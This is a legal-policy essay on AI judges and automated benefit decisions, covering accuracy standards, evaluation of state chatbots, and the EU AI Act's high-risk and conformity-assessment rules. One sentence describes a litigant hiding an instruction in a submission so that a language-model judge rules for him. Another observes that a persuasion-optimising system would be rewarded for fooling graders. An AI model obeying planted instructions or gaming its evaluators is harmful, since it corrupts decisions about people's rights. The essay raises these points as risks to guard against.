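Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, wants to keep accuracy as the standard. He observes that lawyers usually ask whether a machine would be accurate enough to justify the savings, but if it were more accurate than a human judge, nobody would have to make that trade. He describes three ways to establish that a machine is more accurate: the consensus path, where everyone concerned agrees that it is; the comparison path, where a measurement shows it; and the process path, where the machine uses a method that ought to produce better decisions.

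Hasday finds a consensus of this kind in baseball, but not about any court. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it did not. Human umpires get about 8 per cent of these calls wrong. A radar system is much more accurate, as even its critics concede. When Hasday wrote in early 2025, the highest minor league was using the system, and Major League Baseball hoped to introduce it as soon as 2026. In the version planned for the major leagues, a human umpire calls every pitch, and each team gets two or three challenges to appeal calls to the machine. A team loses a challenge only if the machine upholds the call, so it makes sense to challenge only clear mistakes.

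To explain the consensus, Hasday imagines that 95 pitches in every 100 have a clear right answer and five are open to dispute. Umpires who miss 8 per cent of the clear ones make 7.6 mistakes, and the machine makes none. Even if the machine got all five disputed pitches wrong, it would make fewer mistakes than the umpires. Courts get a different mix, because people seldom pay lawyers to fight over clear cases. Hasday thinks asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications may have a mix closer to baseball's. Benefit claims probably do too, since an agency has to decide every application it gets.

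Somebody still has to define a strike for the machine. The rule book describes a three-dimensional zone, but umpires usually call a ball when a pitch only clips its edge, and players expect them to. Major League Baseball therefore gave the minor-league machine a flat zone, contrary to the written rule. Because that choice affects every game, a mistake in it does more damage than any one umpire could. Hasday considers this the strongest criticism of the robot umpire, but replies that at most it is a reason to leave the disputed pitches to people.

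### Matching a higher court

The comparison path requires an agreed purpose, a way to measure how well decisions serve it, and evidence that the machine scores better. Hasday uses bail to show how hard these requirements are to meet. Some researchers say that algorithms could jail fewer people without increasing crime. Critics argue that reducing racial disparities is an equally important purpose. They also object to the measurements, because someone who misses a hearing may simply have forgotten it, and arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. Others doubt that the algorithms predict any better than people do.

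Hasday's own measure is how often a higher court agrees with a judge's decisions. Courts would assign cases at random to human and machine judges of the same rank, and human judges above them would review the results. His example is the Board of Immigration Appeals, a body of up to 23 members that reviews immigration judges' rulings on the written record. Some members would move to a new reviewing court, machines would take their seats, and the new court would check a random sample of decisions from the machines and the remaining human members. Hasday would leave out cases where the higher court overruled a precedent that the lower judge had to follow. Some human members would stay on the Board permanently so that the comparison could continue.

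Random sampling catches wrong decisions that nobody appeals, which reversal rates miss, but it does not show that the reviewers are right. Hasday relies on the assumption, built into any court hierarchy, that higher judges are more accurate than lower ones. In the benefits case, if the reviewers also treated harvest pay as year-round income, the system's worst mistake would count as a success. The reviewers should also not know whether a person or a machine made each decision, as in Volokh's test, or their opinion of machines will affect the score.

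### Copying the majority

The process path relies on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, the majority is right more often than any one member. Hasday's machine would predict how each judge on a court would rule in a case and then issue the majority's decision.

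Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent), which makes 64.8 per cent. With eleven judges, at least six must be right. The chance that a particular six are right and the other five wrong is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, and there are 462 ways to choose the six. The same calculation for the larger majorities gives:

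| Judges who are right | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 22.1% | 23.6% | 17.7% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 75.3% |

Someone whose case went to one of the eleven judges at random would have a 60 per cent chance of a correct decision. A machine that always predicted the majority's decision correctly would raise that chance to about 75 per cent, without knowing any law beyond what it needed to predict the judges.

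Under Hasday's conditions, the case must have two possible outcomes, and each judge in a defined group of equally qualified judges must be equally likely to get it and must decide independently. He thinks a motion to dismiss a lawsuit in a federal trial court meets all of these conditions. A commercial service already predicts how individual judges will rule on such motions.

When judges' votes are predicted, the result can depend on how they are counted. In Hasday's example, two judges each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion and a third is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's most likely vote gives a two-to-one majority for granting, but averaging their probabilities gives a five-in-nine chance that a randomly assigned judge would deny it. He prefers averaging in theory, although it gives more weight to predictable judges.

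A bigger problem is that, under the same theorem, a majority is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each of the eleven judges were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 25 per cent of the time. Hasday answers that judging would be pointless if judges did no better than chance, which is fair for cases in general but not for every type of case. Judges who all learned the same mistaken reading of a rule will be wrong together, and copying their majority would make the mistake universal. Even if they never discussed a case, they would not be independent in the sense the theorem requires.

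### Predictability as a rival measure

Performance can mean predictability rather than accuracy. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 in which people write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe something they plan to do and learn whether it is legal. If the government later prosecutes them for it, the model's ruling must match the answer it gave. Textualists hold that judges should follow the words of a statute rather than what its drafters supposedly intended. Kieffaber argues that predictability is textualism's only real aim, so an honest textualist must welcome Judge.AI.

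This is attractive because the answer is binding. Under current US law, someone who follows a government employee's mistaken advice generally cannot hold the government to it, and the same would probably be true of a chatbot's advice. But Kieffaber tells readers to assume that the model works. A benefits system that told seasonal workers in advance that it would refuse them would be predictable but still wrong.

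### Evaluation as a constitutional duty

Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies have to measure their systems whether or not they accept performance as the ground for authorisation. Under *Mathews*, courts must weigh the risk of a mistaken decision. If an agency has never measured its system's error rate, neither the agency nor a court can weigh that risk. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for measurement. The federal litigation over Michigan's fraud system came to depend heavily on the wording of the system's notices, and much less on why the system was so often wrong. Their reading of *Mathews* is persuasive, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

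To show how little agencies check their chatbots, researchers tested those that 25 states offered to people claiming unemployment benefits. They asked how to file a claim, which documents to bring, and whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Fourteen chatbots gave useful answers to the first question, eight to the second and six to the third. Georgia had said its chatbot identified requests accurately 99 per cent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents.

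Five states' chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and Ho and colleagues asked them eleven harder questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's got ten right, and South Dakota's got three. Florida's correctly stated that a claimant must have earned one and a half times her best quarter's wages, then said that $7,000 was not enough for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, although the threshold was $4,500. These chatbots advise people and do not decide claims, but bad advice can do the same harm as a refusal. Someone wrongly told that she is ineligible may never apply, so her case would not be counted as a refusal.

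The US tax service, the IRS, shows that an agency can do better. In 1978 auditors working for Congress found that 87 per cent of the answers from its telephone help line were correct. In 1987 they found that 38 per cent were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed their methods and the next year set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors found reliable. By 2023 it reported that 90.4 per cent of its answers on tax law were accurate. The auditors admitted that nobody knew what a representative set of questions would look like, but they and the IRS had agreed on questions good enough to reveal a problem.

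The IRS also tried out software that prompted its staff with questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21 per cent improvement in accuracy. The auditors pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to pay for more until further testing was done. Any claim that a system and an official work well together would have the same weakness if nobody recorded what the official did.

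### Convincing but wrong

Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a father who faces a penalty for pushing a baby stroller through a park that bans vehicles. A brilliant opinion in favour of the penalty makes a reader think the case is closer than she had assumed, but she still disagrees with it. A one-line opinion against the penalty doesn't change her view at all, though she thinks it is right.

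This example does not refute Volokh's test, because he counts graders as persuaded when they end up agreeing with the opinion, so the one-line opinion would win. But graders can agree with an opinion that is wrong. Suppose the system writes that a claimant earned $4,000 in September and so exceeded the monthly limit. The arithmetic is correct and the reasoning is clear, and graders who do not know that she picks fruit for one month a year will probably accept it.

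Volokh trusts retired judges to see through manipulation because they have spent decades listening to skilled advocates. But in court, an opposing lawyer was usually there to point out what those advocates left out. His machine also chooses whichever result it can defend most convincingly, so any way of fooling the panel would improve its score. Volokh says we would condemn a judge who chose the result most likely to persuade voters. Test organisers could reduce the problem by giving graders the whole file and a reply from the losing side, and by including cases whose facts the organisers already know, as Volokh would do for fact-finding. His fallback argument is that human judges are also chosen for convincing evaluators. That is true, but human candidates can seldom optimise every decision for the people grading them.

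### Whether average is good enough

Volokh's main reply to the charge that average is too low a standard is that refusing a system that matches ordinary judges leaves people with ordinary judges, who cost more and take longer. He also expects software to keep improving, while the human average probably won't improve much.

This works well if the system and the human judges make similar mistakes, but an average can hide who bears them, as it does with the seasonal workers. A system that passes on average should therefore also have to meet a limit on how much worse any identifiable group may do.

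The average human judge can also perform poorly because the government has overloaded its judges. Hasday cites an estimate that members of the Board of Immigration Appeals each decide about five cases per working day, and many observers blame the workload for their errors. A machine that only matched them would pass Volokh's test, which would reward the government for overloading them. It would be better to compare the machine with the best arrangement the same money could buy, which might be more judges or human judges working with the machine. Hasday suggests testing the latter.

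Agencies often don't know how well their own staff perform. Wisconsin trained a model on past unemployment claims and used it to clear a backlog, letting it approve claims but never refuse them. A senior official said it "made no mistakes", but state auditors found projected weekly error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 per cent, and the agency had tested the model's accuracy only before putting it to use. The nearest federal figure for ordinary decisions is an error rate of 29 to 33 per cent, but it includes procedural faults such as poor explanations, so it does not show whether the model did better than the staff. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that testing only the software is unfair when nobody tests the people it replaces. The remedy is to test both on the same files, which is also the only way to compare their performance.

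## Controlled design as the ground: the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements

Testing a system and an agency's officials on the same files reveals little about kinds of claim missing from those files, and someone still has to judge which decisions are wrong. Inspecting how the supplier built the system eases both problems. For example, an inspector can check whether the training records include people with seasonal earnings. This doesn't require deciding anyone's claim, and it can happen before the agency has refused anybody.

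The best argument for controlled design as a ground for authorisation is that many faults are visible in how people made a system, before anyone tests it or contests its decisions. Hearings correct mistakes one at a time, and only for people who turn up, while tests find only the mistakes that testers thought to look for. Without knowing any recipient's correct budget, an inspector could have discovered how many records Idaho threw out of the data behind its care-budget formula.

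Regulators already check how a product is made when samples are poor evidence of its quality. Medicines inspectors visit the factory as well as testing pills, because one good pill doesn't guarantee the next batch. Software also changes whenever its supplier updates it. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives another reason for this approach. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether a benefit scheme has treated someone unfairly. Even if nobody can follow the reasoning, inspectors can examine the data, test results, records and arrangements for supervision.

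A supplier can follow every required step and still build a system that decides badly, so good process is only indirect evidence of good decisions. An agency that can measure errors directly should do so. But indirect evidence is worth more in law than in most fields, because people often disagree about which decision was correct.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns this idea into detailed legal requirements. It places most of its duties on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market. It places some on the deployer, here the agency or court that uses the system. An agency that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

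### How a system becomes high-risk

The detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. The first covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, and two of its entries concern decisions about people's rights. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

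The high-risk requirements apply only to AI systems, which roughly means software that infers how to produce its output. A program that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act, even if it harms many people. Colorado's benefits system might have been exempt for this reason. The boundary is unclear, though. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes expert and knowledge-based systems in its list of technologies for outside assessors.

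The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains dozens of worked examples. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which adding a human reviewer does not change. The hypothetical benefits system would therefore be high-risk whether it decided alone or only recommended an outcome to an official. Point 5(a) does not mention refusing a new claim, but the Commission interprets it to cover refusals because a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, mentions them.

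The European Commission reads "judicial authority" in point 8(a) narrowly, as an independent body, established by law, that makes binding decisions in the administration of justice. This excludes administrative bodies that decide cases, such as competition authorities. A planning board that used software to draft its rulings would probably fall under neither entry, although its rulings bind people too. Lawyers' own software is also excluded, since lawyers do not act on the court's behalf. Systems used in alternative dispute resolution are covered only if the outcome has legal effect for at least one party, so a system that drafts arbitral awards is high-risk, while one that suggests terms for a voluntary settlement generally is not.

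### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system that falls under an Annex III entry can still escape the requirements. Under Article 6(3), the provider may treat it as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
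- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files.

None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their health, reliability or economic situation from their data. Most software that assesses a claimant probably does this. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers anticipate, and the draft supports this. A provider cannot qualify for an exemption just by requiring a human to sign. It also cannot qualify by splitting a drafting system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influenced a decision.

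Providers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk requirements. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. An agency buying software that its provider considers exempt would be wise to ask for it too.

The Commission sometimes treats the same task differently in a court and in a benefits office:

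| Task | Court | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting or recommending a decision | High-risk | High-risk |
| Transcribing speech | Outside point 8(a) | Exempt, even with a summary, if the official was present and can check it |
| Summarising | Possibly high-risk if it summarises the key arguments at a hearing | Exempt for medical reports if the official must also review the relevant information in them |
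| Finding the law | High-risk if it picks precedents from the facts of the case, but not if it is only a search engine | High-risk if it answers legal questions about a particular claim; general references may be exempt |
| Sorting incoming cases | Exempt if it only identifies the type of case, but not if it recommends whether to admit it | High-risk if it flags possible fraud, but not if it only picks the official who will handle the claim |

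In the European Commission's small claims example, a system is high-risk if it generates decisions or draft decisions in cases below a set value, or payment orders for undisputed debts. No exemption applies, even though the sums are small, because the output is so close to the final decision.

Transcription falls outside the high-risk category because its purpose is only to record what people said. The Commission concedes that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. If the software dropped the word "not" from a tenant's evidence, the error could decide a dispute over a deposit, and a judge might question the transcript less readily than a draft judgment. Classifying systems by purpose makes the law easier to apply, but it leaves out a component that can do the same harm as the systems it covers.

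These examples could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have published one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

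### What the provider must show

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to people's rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. For the benefits system, the risks should include irregular earnings and officials who sign drafts without reading them. For a small-claims system, an obvious risk is that the defendant never replies, leaving the software with only one side's story. The provider must commit to a standard by choosing the thresholds, but the article does not specify how demanding they must be.

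Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative, suited to the place and people concerned and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A provider that trained the benefits system on files from large cities would have to notice that they contained few fruit pickers. Errors in past decisions are a harder problem. If officials wrongly refused 8 per cent of claimants, those refusals would count as correct answers in the data, and somebody would have to decide at least a sample of the cases again. Providers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions that the 2026 amendments extended to deployers.

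Article 11 requires providers to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the design choices, what the provider optimised the system for, the data, the test results, and the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups. If the supplier had chosen to treat a good month's pay as typical of the year, that assumption ought to appear here. But the documentation is for regulators, and the article gives a refused claimant no right to see it, so a similar rule would not have helped the Houston teachers check their scores. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it, and since the 2026 amendments they do so through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

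Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, much like the audit trail Citron proposed in 2008. A useful log for a drafting system would hold the model version, its input, its draft, and any changes the official made. The Act prescribes the contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, so providers of systems for benefits agencies and courts have more discretion. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months. An agency with delays like those in *Mathews* would have to keep its logs much longer, or they could be deleted before anybody examined them.

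Article 13 requires the supplier to give the agency or court instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. If the supplier knew that its system misjudged irregular earnings, it would have to disclose this, and the agency could send those claims to officials. A court would want to know whether the supplier had tested its small-claims drafts on contested cases or mainly on unpaid bills that nobody disputed. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

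Article 14 makes human oversight partly a matter of design. The provider must build the system so that supervisors can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The article does not require a person to check every decision.

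Suppose the benefits agency nevertheless wanted an official to check every refusal. The system refuses 20,000 claims a year, so at ten minutes each the checks would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two officials working full time, which is affordable. But the screen would have to show each month's earnings separately, because even a careful official would miss the harvest-pay mistake in a draft that gave only an annual total.

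Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions. Robustness includes coping with faulty input, such as a monthly wage that a claimant has entered as annual income. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against the system's past decisions reinforcing its biases. Language models that read the parties' documents have a particular security problem, because a litigant could hide an instruction in a submission telling the model to rule in his favour. The system would have to resist such instructions.

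### The agency's assessment and the claimant's explanation

A supplier in another country may not know that the agency's region depends on fruit picking, but the agency should. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they may suffer, and how people will supervise it. It must also plan what to do if things go wrong, including how to handle complaints. This is probably the stage when someone is most likely to think of seasonal workers.

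The agency must send the result of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. The European Union's 2026 amendments let agencies refer to a data protection assessment they have already done, and instruct the AI Office, a Commission body, to produce a template questionnaire. These changes save work, but they also make it easier to complete the form without asking whom the system affects. A private arbitration company that provides no public service would not have to do the assessment.

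Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects her. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, a seasonal worker could learn that software had drafted her refusal, and that the main reason was an annual income of $48,000, calculated by multiplying her September pay of $4,000 by twelve. She would recognize the mistake because she does not work all year.

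Article 86 is much weaker than a hearing. The affected person has to ask for the explanation, which comes after the refusal, and the article gives her no right to a new decision. It is also unclear what the "main elements" of the decision would be if the refusal depended on patterns in thousands of other people's files. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, as data protection law does for some automated decisions.

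### An accuracy requirement without a number

The Act does not state how accurate a system has to be, with good reason, since Annex III also covers exam marking, border control and credit scoring, and no single error rate would suit them all. Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gap, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

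In the invented case, the supplier could truthfully declare that its system wrongly refuses 5 per cent of claimants, a rival could declare 12 per cent, and both would meet the duty to declare. Each provider first judges whether its own level is "appropriate", and a regulator or court can dispute that judgment later. The Act does not require anyone to measure the officials' error rate, although their 8 per cent would be the obvious benchmark. Compliance alone therefore cannot show a claimant that the system does better than the people it replaced.

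The requirement does have some force. A regulator that learned the system wrongly refused half of all seasonal workers could argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable under Article 9 and that the data were unrepresentative under Article 10. But a provider that had never thought of seasonal workers as a group would have no error rate to report for them.

The Act makes suppliers test, record and disclose. This produces evidence about a system's performance, but someone else has to decide what level of performance is good enough. An agency could set that standard itself by writing maximum error rates into the purchase contract, both for claimants overall and for named groups such as seasonal workers.

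### Software that decides alone

Point 8(a) covers systems that assist a judicial authority. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Neither provision directly addresses a state that lets software issue small-claims judgments without any judge reading them.

On a literal reading, a system that replaces the judge might escape the requirements altogether, because it has no judge to assist and the European Commission treats the list in Annex III as exhaustive. The strange result would be that the requirements apply to software that drafts judgments but not to software that issues them. The Commission's draft suggests that the Commission would reject this reading. In it, the Commission interprets the entry as covering help with the full judicial assessment of a case, and the small-claims example puts the word "draft" in brackets,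 which seems to include systems that generate the decision itself. Another argument for covering an automated judge is that it does everything an assistant does and also issues the decision.

The most sensible reading of the Act is that an automated judge would be high-risk, and that the Act itself neither bans nor authorises it. The Act's list of prohibited practices does not include automated judging, and Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, not that they make each decision. Recital 61 supports reading the Act as a ban, but recitals help courts interpret a law and are not binding themselves. A ban would have to come from elsewhere, such as national constitutions or the right to an independent tribunal in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

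Recital 61 concerns judges, so it does not protect benefit claimants in the same way. Under point 5(a), the Commission gives the example of a system that generates the decision on whether an applicant is eligible, and classifies it as high-risk without suggesting that it is unlawful. Under the AI Act, an agency may therefore let software refuse claims on its own if the system meets the requirements, although the agency still needs a legal power to do so. A claimant who challenged such a refusal in court could then get a ruling from a human judge.

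Consumer disputes settled outside court are closer to benefits in this respect. A 2025 amendment to the EU directive on these disputes gives the parties a right to know when automated means are used in the decision and to request a human review of the outcome. The right to a review suggests that software is sometimes allowed to produce the outcome.

### When the requirements start

Articles 6 to 27 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

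Systems already on the market or in use before that date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the benefits agency introduced its system in late November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could run it for two years and eight months without meeting the requirements. In that time it would wrongly refuse about 8,000 seasonal workers. A private arbitration service with an unchanged system might never have to comply. The exemption also applies to a product model rather than to each copy, so a supplier that had lawfully sold one copy before the deadline could go on selling the same design to other private customers. Suppliers that often make major changes to their systems would benefit less.

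The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026, but it is of little use to claimants for now. Its right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not yet apply. The exemption for older systems probably also covers every system in use today. A seasonal worker who wants to know why software refused her claim must still rely on data protection law and her own country's administrative law.

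## Conformity assessment: who checks a system, and against what

From December 2027, the provider of a new benefits or court system must decide whether it meets the AI Act's requirements before anyone uses it. A court that buys drafting software with a CE marking is therefore relying on the provider's own assessment, possibly without any check by an outside body.

### How a supplier assesses its own system

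Article 43 sets the procedure for each kind of high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text with the July 2026 changes. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include benefits and justice, the provider must use internal control, meaning a conformity assessment that it carries out itself. Annex VI lists what it has to check, and later articles add some formalities. The supplier of the hypothetical benefits system would have to:

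1. check that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and maintains its products, meets the Act's rules;
2. go through the technical documentation and judge whether the system meets the requirements on risk, data, records, oversight and accuracy;
3. check that the way it built the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after release, match the documentation;
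4. sign an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and keep it for ten years;
5. affix the CE marking;
6. register itself and the system in an EU database.

When a supplier assesses its own system, ISO/IEC terminology calls the result a declaration rather than a certificate. The supplier can start selling the system without outside approval, but regulators can later demand the documents and order the supplier to fix or withdraw the system.

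Registration may be the most useful step for claimants. The entry for a benefits or court system is public and must include the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. A welfare lawyer could look up that figure without suing. A public agency must also register its own use of the system, with a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment.

### When an outside body has to look

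The Act is stricter about biometric systems (Annex III, point 1). Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the European Commission issues in their place. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the regulator acts as the notified body.

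Suppose the benefits agency also bought a camera that judged from claimants' faces whether they were nervous at interview. Emotion recognition counts as biometric, so if there were no standards to follow, the camera's supplier would need a notified body to assess the camera, although the supplier of the system that refuses the claims would not need one for that system.

A notified body can check much of what Annex VI leaves to the supplier. It examines the documentation and, where it needs to, gets full access to the training and test data. If the supplier's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems, and it audits the supplier periodically during that time. In the benefits case, an assessor with the training files could count the seasonal workers in them, but only if she thought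 to do so. If a notified body was involved, its number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can tell which procedure the supplier used.

The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to automated systems used in benefits and justice by delegated act, without proposing a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

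### Changes after release

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

Updating the benefits system's income limit every April would therefore need no new assessment if the supplier had planned for it. Using the system to flag suspected fraud would need one, because that is a new purpose. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one is harder to classify, but it would probably need a new assessment if the supplier had not planned it, since the new model will make different mistakes. A line in the documentation such as "regular updates to improve accuracy"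 should not be enough to avoid that assessment, because the Act refers to changes in the system and its performance that the provider has already determined.

Under internal control, the supplier decides whether an update requires a new assessment. A supplier with a notified body must report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides. Who decides may matter more in practice than the first assessment, because suppliers update software often and a new assessment takes time.

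### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements rely on broad phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these phrases into criteria an engineer can check. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator must start by assuming that the system complies. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but then they must show compliance another way.

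The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard described how to measure wrongful refusals but set no limit on them, following it would show that the supplier had measured properly but would not settle what rate is acceptable. If the standards bodies do not produce a standard, or their work neglects fundamental rights, the Commission may write common specifications that carry the same presumption.

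Article 42 adds a presumption that does not depend on meeting a standard. If the supplier trained and tested its system on data that reflect the place and conditions where the agency will use it, regulators presume that the data suit that setting. A supplier that had used only big-city files could not claim this presumption for a fruit-growing region.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards are late. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a March briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) also noted delays in designating the bodies that would assess systems. Following a draft standard brings no presumption of conformity, because that begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

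When there is no standard to apply, the provider of a biometric system must call in a notified body, while the supplier of a benefits system still assesses itself, using its own reading of what "appropriate" means. Outside scrutiny would be most useful where the requirements are vaguest, but the Act does not provide for it in benefits or courts.

### Certificates for management

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. An independent auditor can certify an organisation against the standard. But *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) explains that the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems, and that a certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

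The benefits supplier could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its system wrongly refused half of all seasonal workers, because the auditor would have checked that the company had a procedure for finding and handling such errors, not whether the procedure had found this one. An agency that receives both documents has an independent statement about the company but only the company's own statement about the system.

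### A self-assessment from start to finish

Autischer and his co-authors, researchers in Graz, also tried to certify a system from an art installation called RIOT, in which a webcam reads viewers' facial expressions and the film changes in response. The original software was no longer being developed, so they rebuilt it to be able to fix any problems they found. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions. They assessed reliability and fairness, and left out other dimensions of similar risk for lack of time.

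The rebuilt system chose the right emotion from four options 54 per cent of the time, which alone might have seemed good enough to pass. Testing showed that it barely distinguished between the answers. Its average confidence was about 27 per cent, compared with 25 for a blind guess, and its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its confidence across the options, was 1.38 out of a possible 1.39. The team could not check fairness because the pictures had no labels for age, race or sex.

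They then enlarged the model, added pictures, used software to label people's characteristics, and tested again:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | not measured | 45.6% |

The team concluded that the new version met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. Self-assessment worked well here as a way of improving a product, because the questions helped the team find faults that were not visible in the accuracy figure, and people with the code and the data could repair them.

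It is weaker evidence that the product is good. The team judged a gap of nearly eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable. It left the poor result for older people alone because it could not find more pictures of them and they were not the installation's main audience. That is reasonable for an art installation, and the researchers say that other uses would require a fix before certification. But a benefits supplier could use the same reasoning to leave a poor result for fruit pickers alone. Also, if the new confidence figure is an average over all the test pictures, the model is now overconfident by about ten points.

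Autischer and colleagues state that they did not establish legal conformity, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not the procedure the Act requires. Emotion recognition also falls under point 1 of Annex III, so until harmonised standards exist, a provider selling such a system under the Act could not certify it alone.

### A European plan for certifying judicial AI

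The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, considered a much stronger scheme. Its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018. Quiniou's 2020 feasibility study examined how CEPEJ could certify products against the charter and translated each of the charter's five principles into indicators that an assessor could check.

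| Principle | Examples of what the assessor would check |
|---|---|
| Respect for fundamental rights | The data omit the parties' names. Where a system predicts rulings, they also omit the judge and the court. The system warns the judge when nobody can explain its report. |
| Non-discrimination | The data omit details that could reveal sensitive characteristics, such as home address. The assessor changes one such detail at a time and compares the results. |
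| Quality and security | The provider already holds a certificate for information security. |
| Transparency, impartiality and fairness | The assessor can read the entire source code, in confidence if necessary. |
| User control | A notice tells litigants that the court is using AI, and they can opt out and have a court hear the case in the ordinary way. |

Most of these checks are more concrete than anything in the AI Act, and two assessors would usually agree on the answer. The right to opt out also goes beyond the Act, which gives a claimant an explanation but no way to refuse the system. But no indicator measures how often the system is right, so a system could pass every check and still misapply the law in a fifth of its cases.

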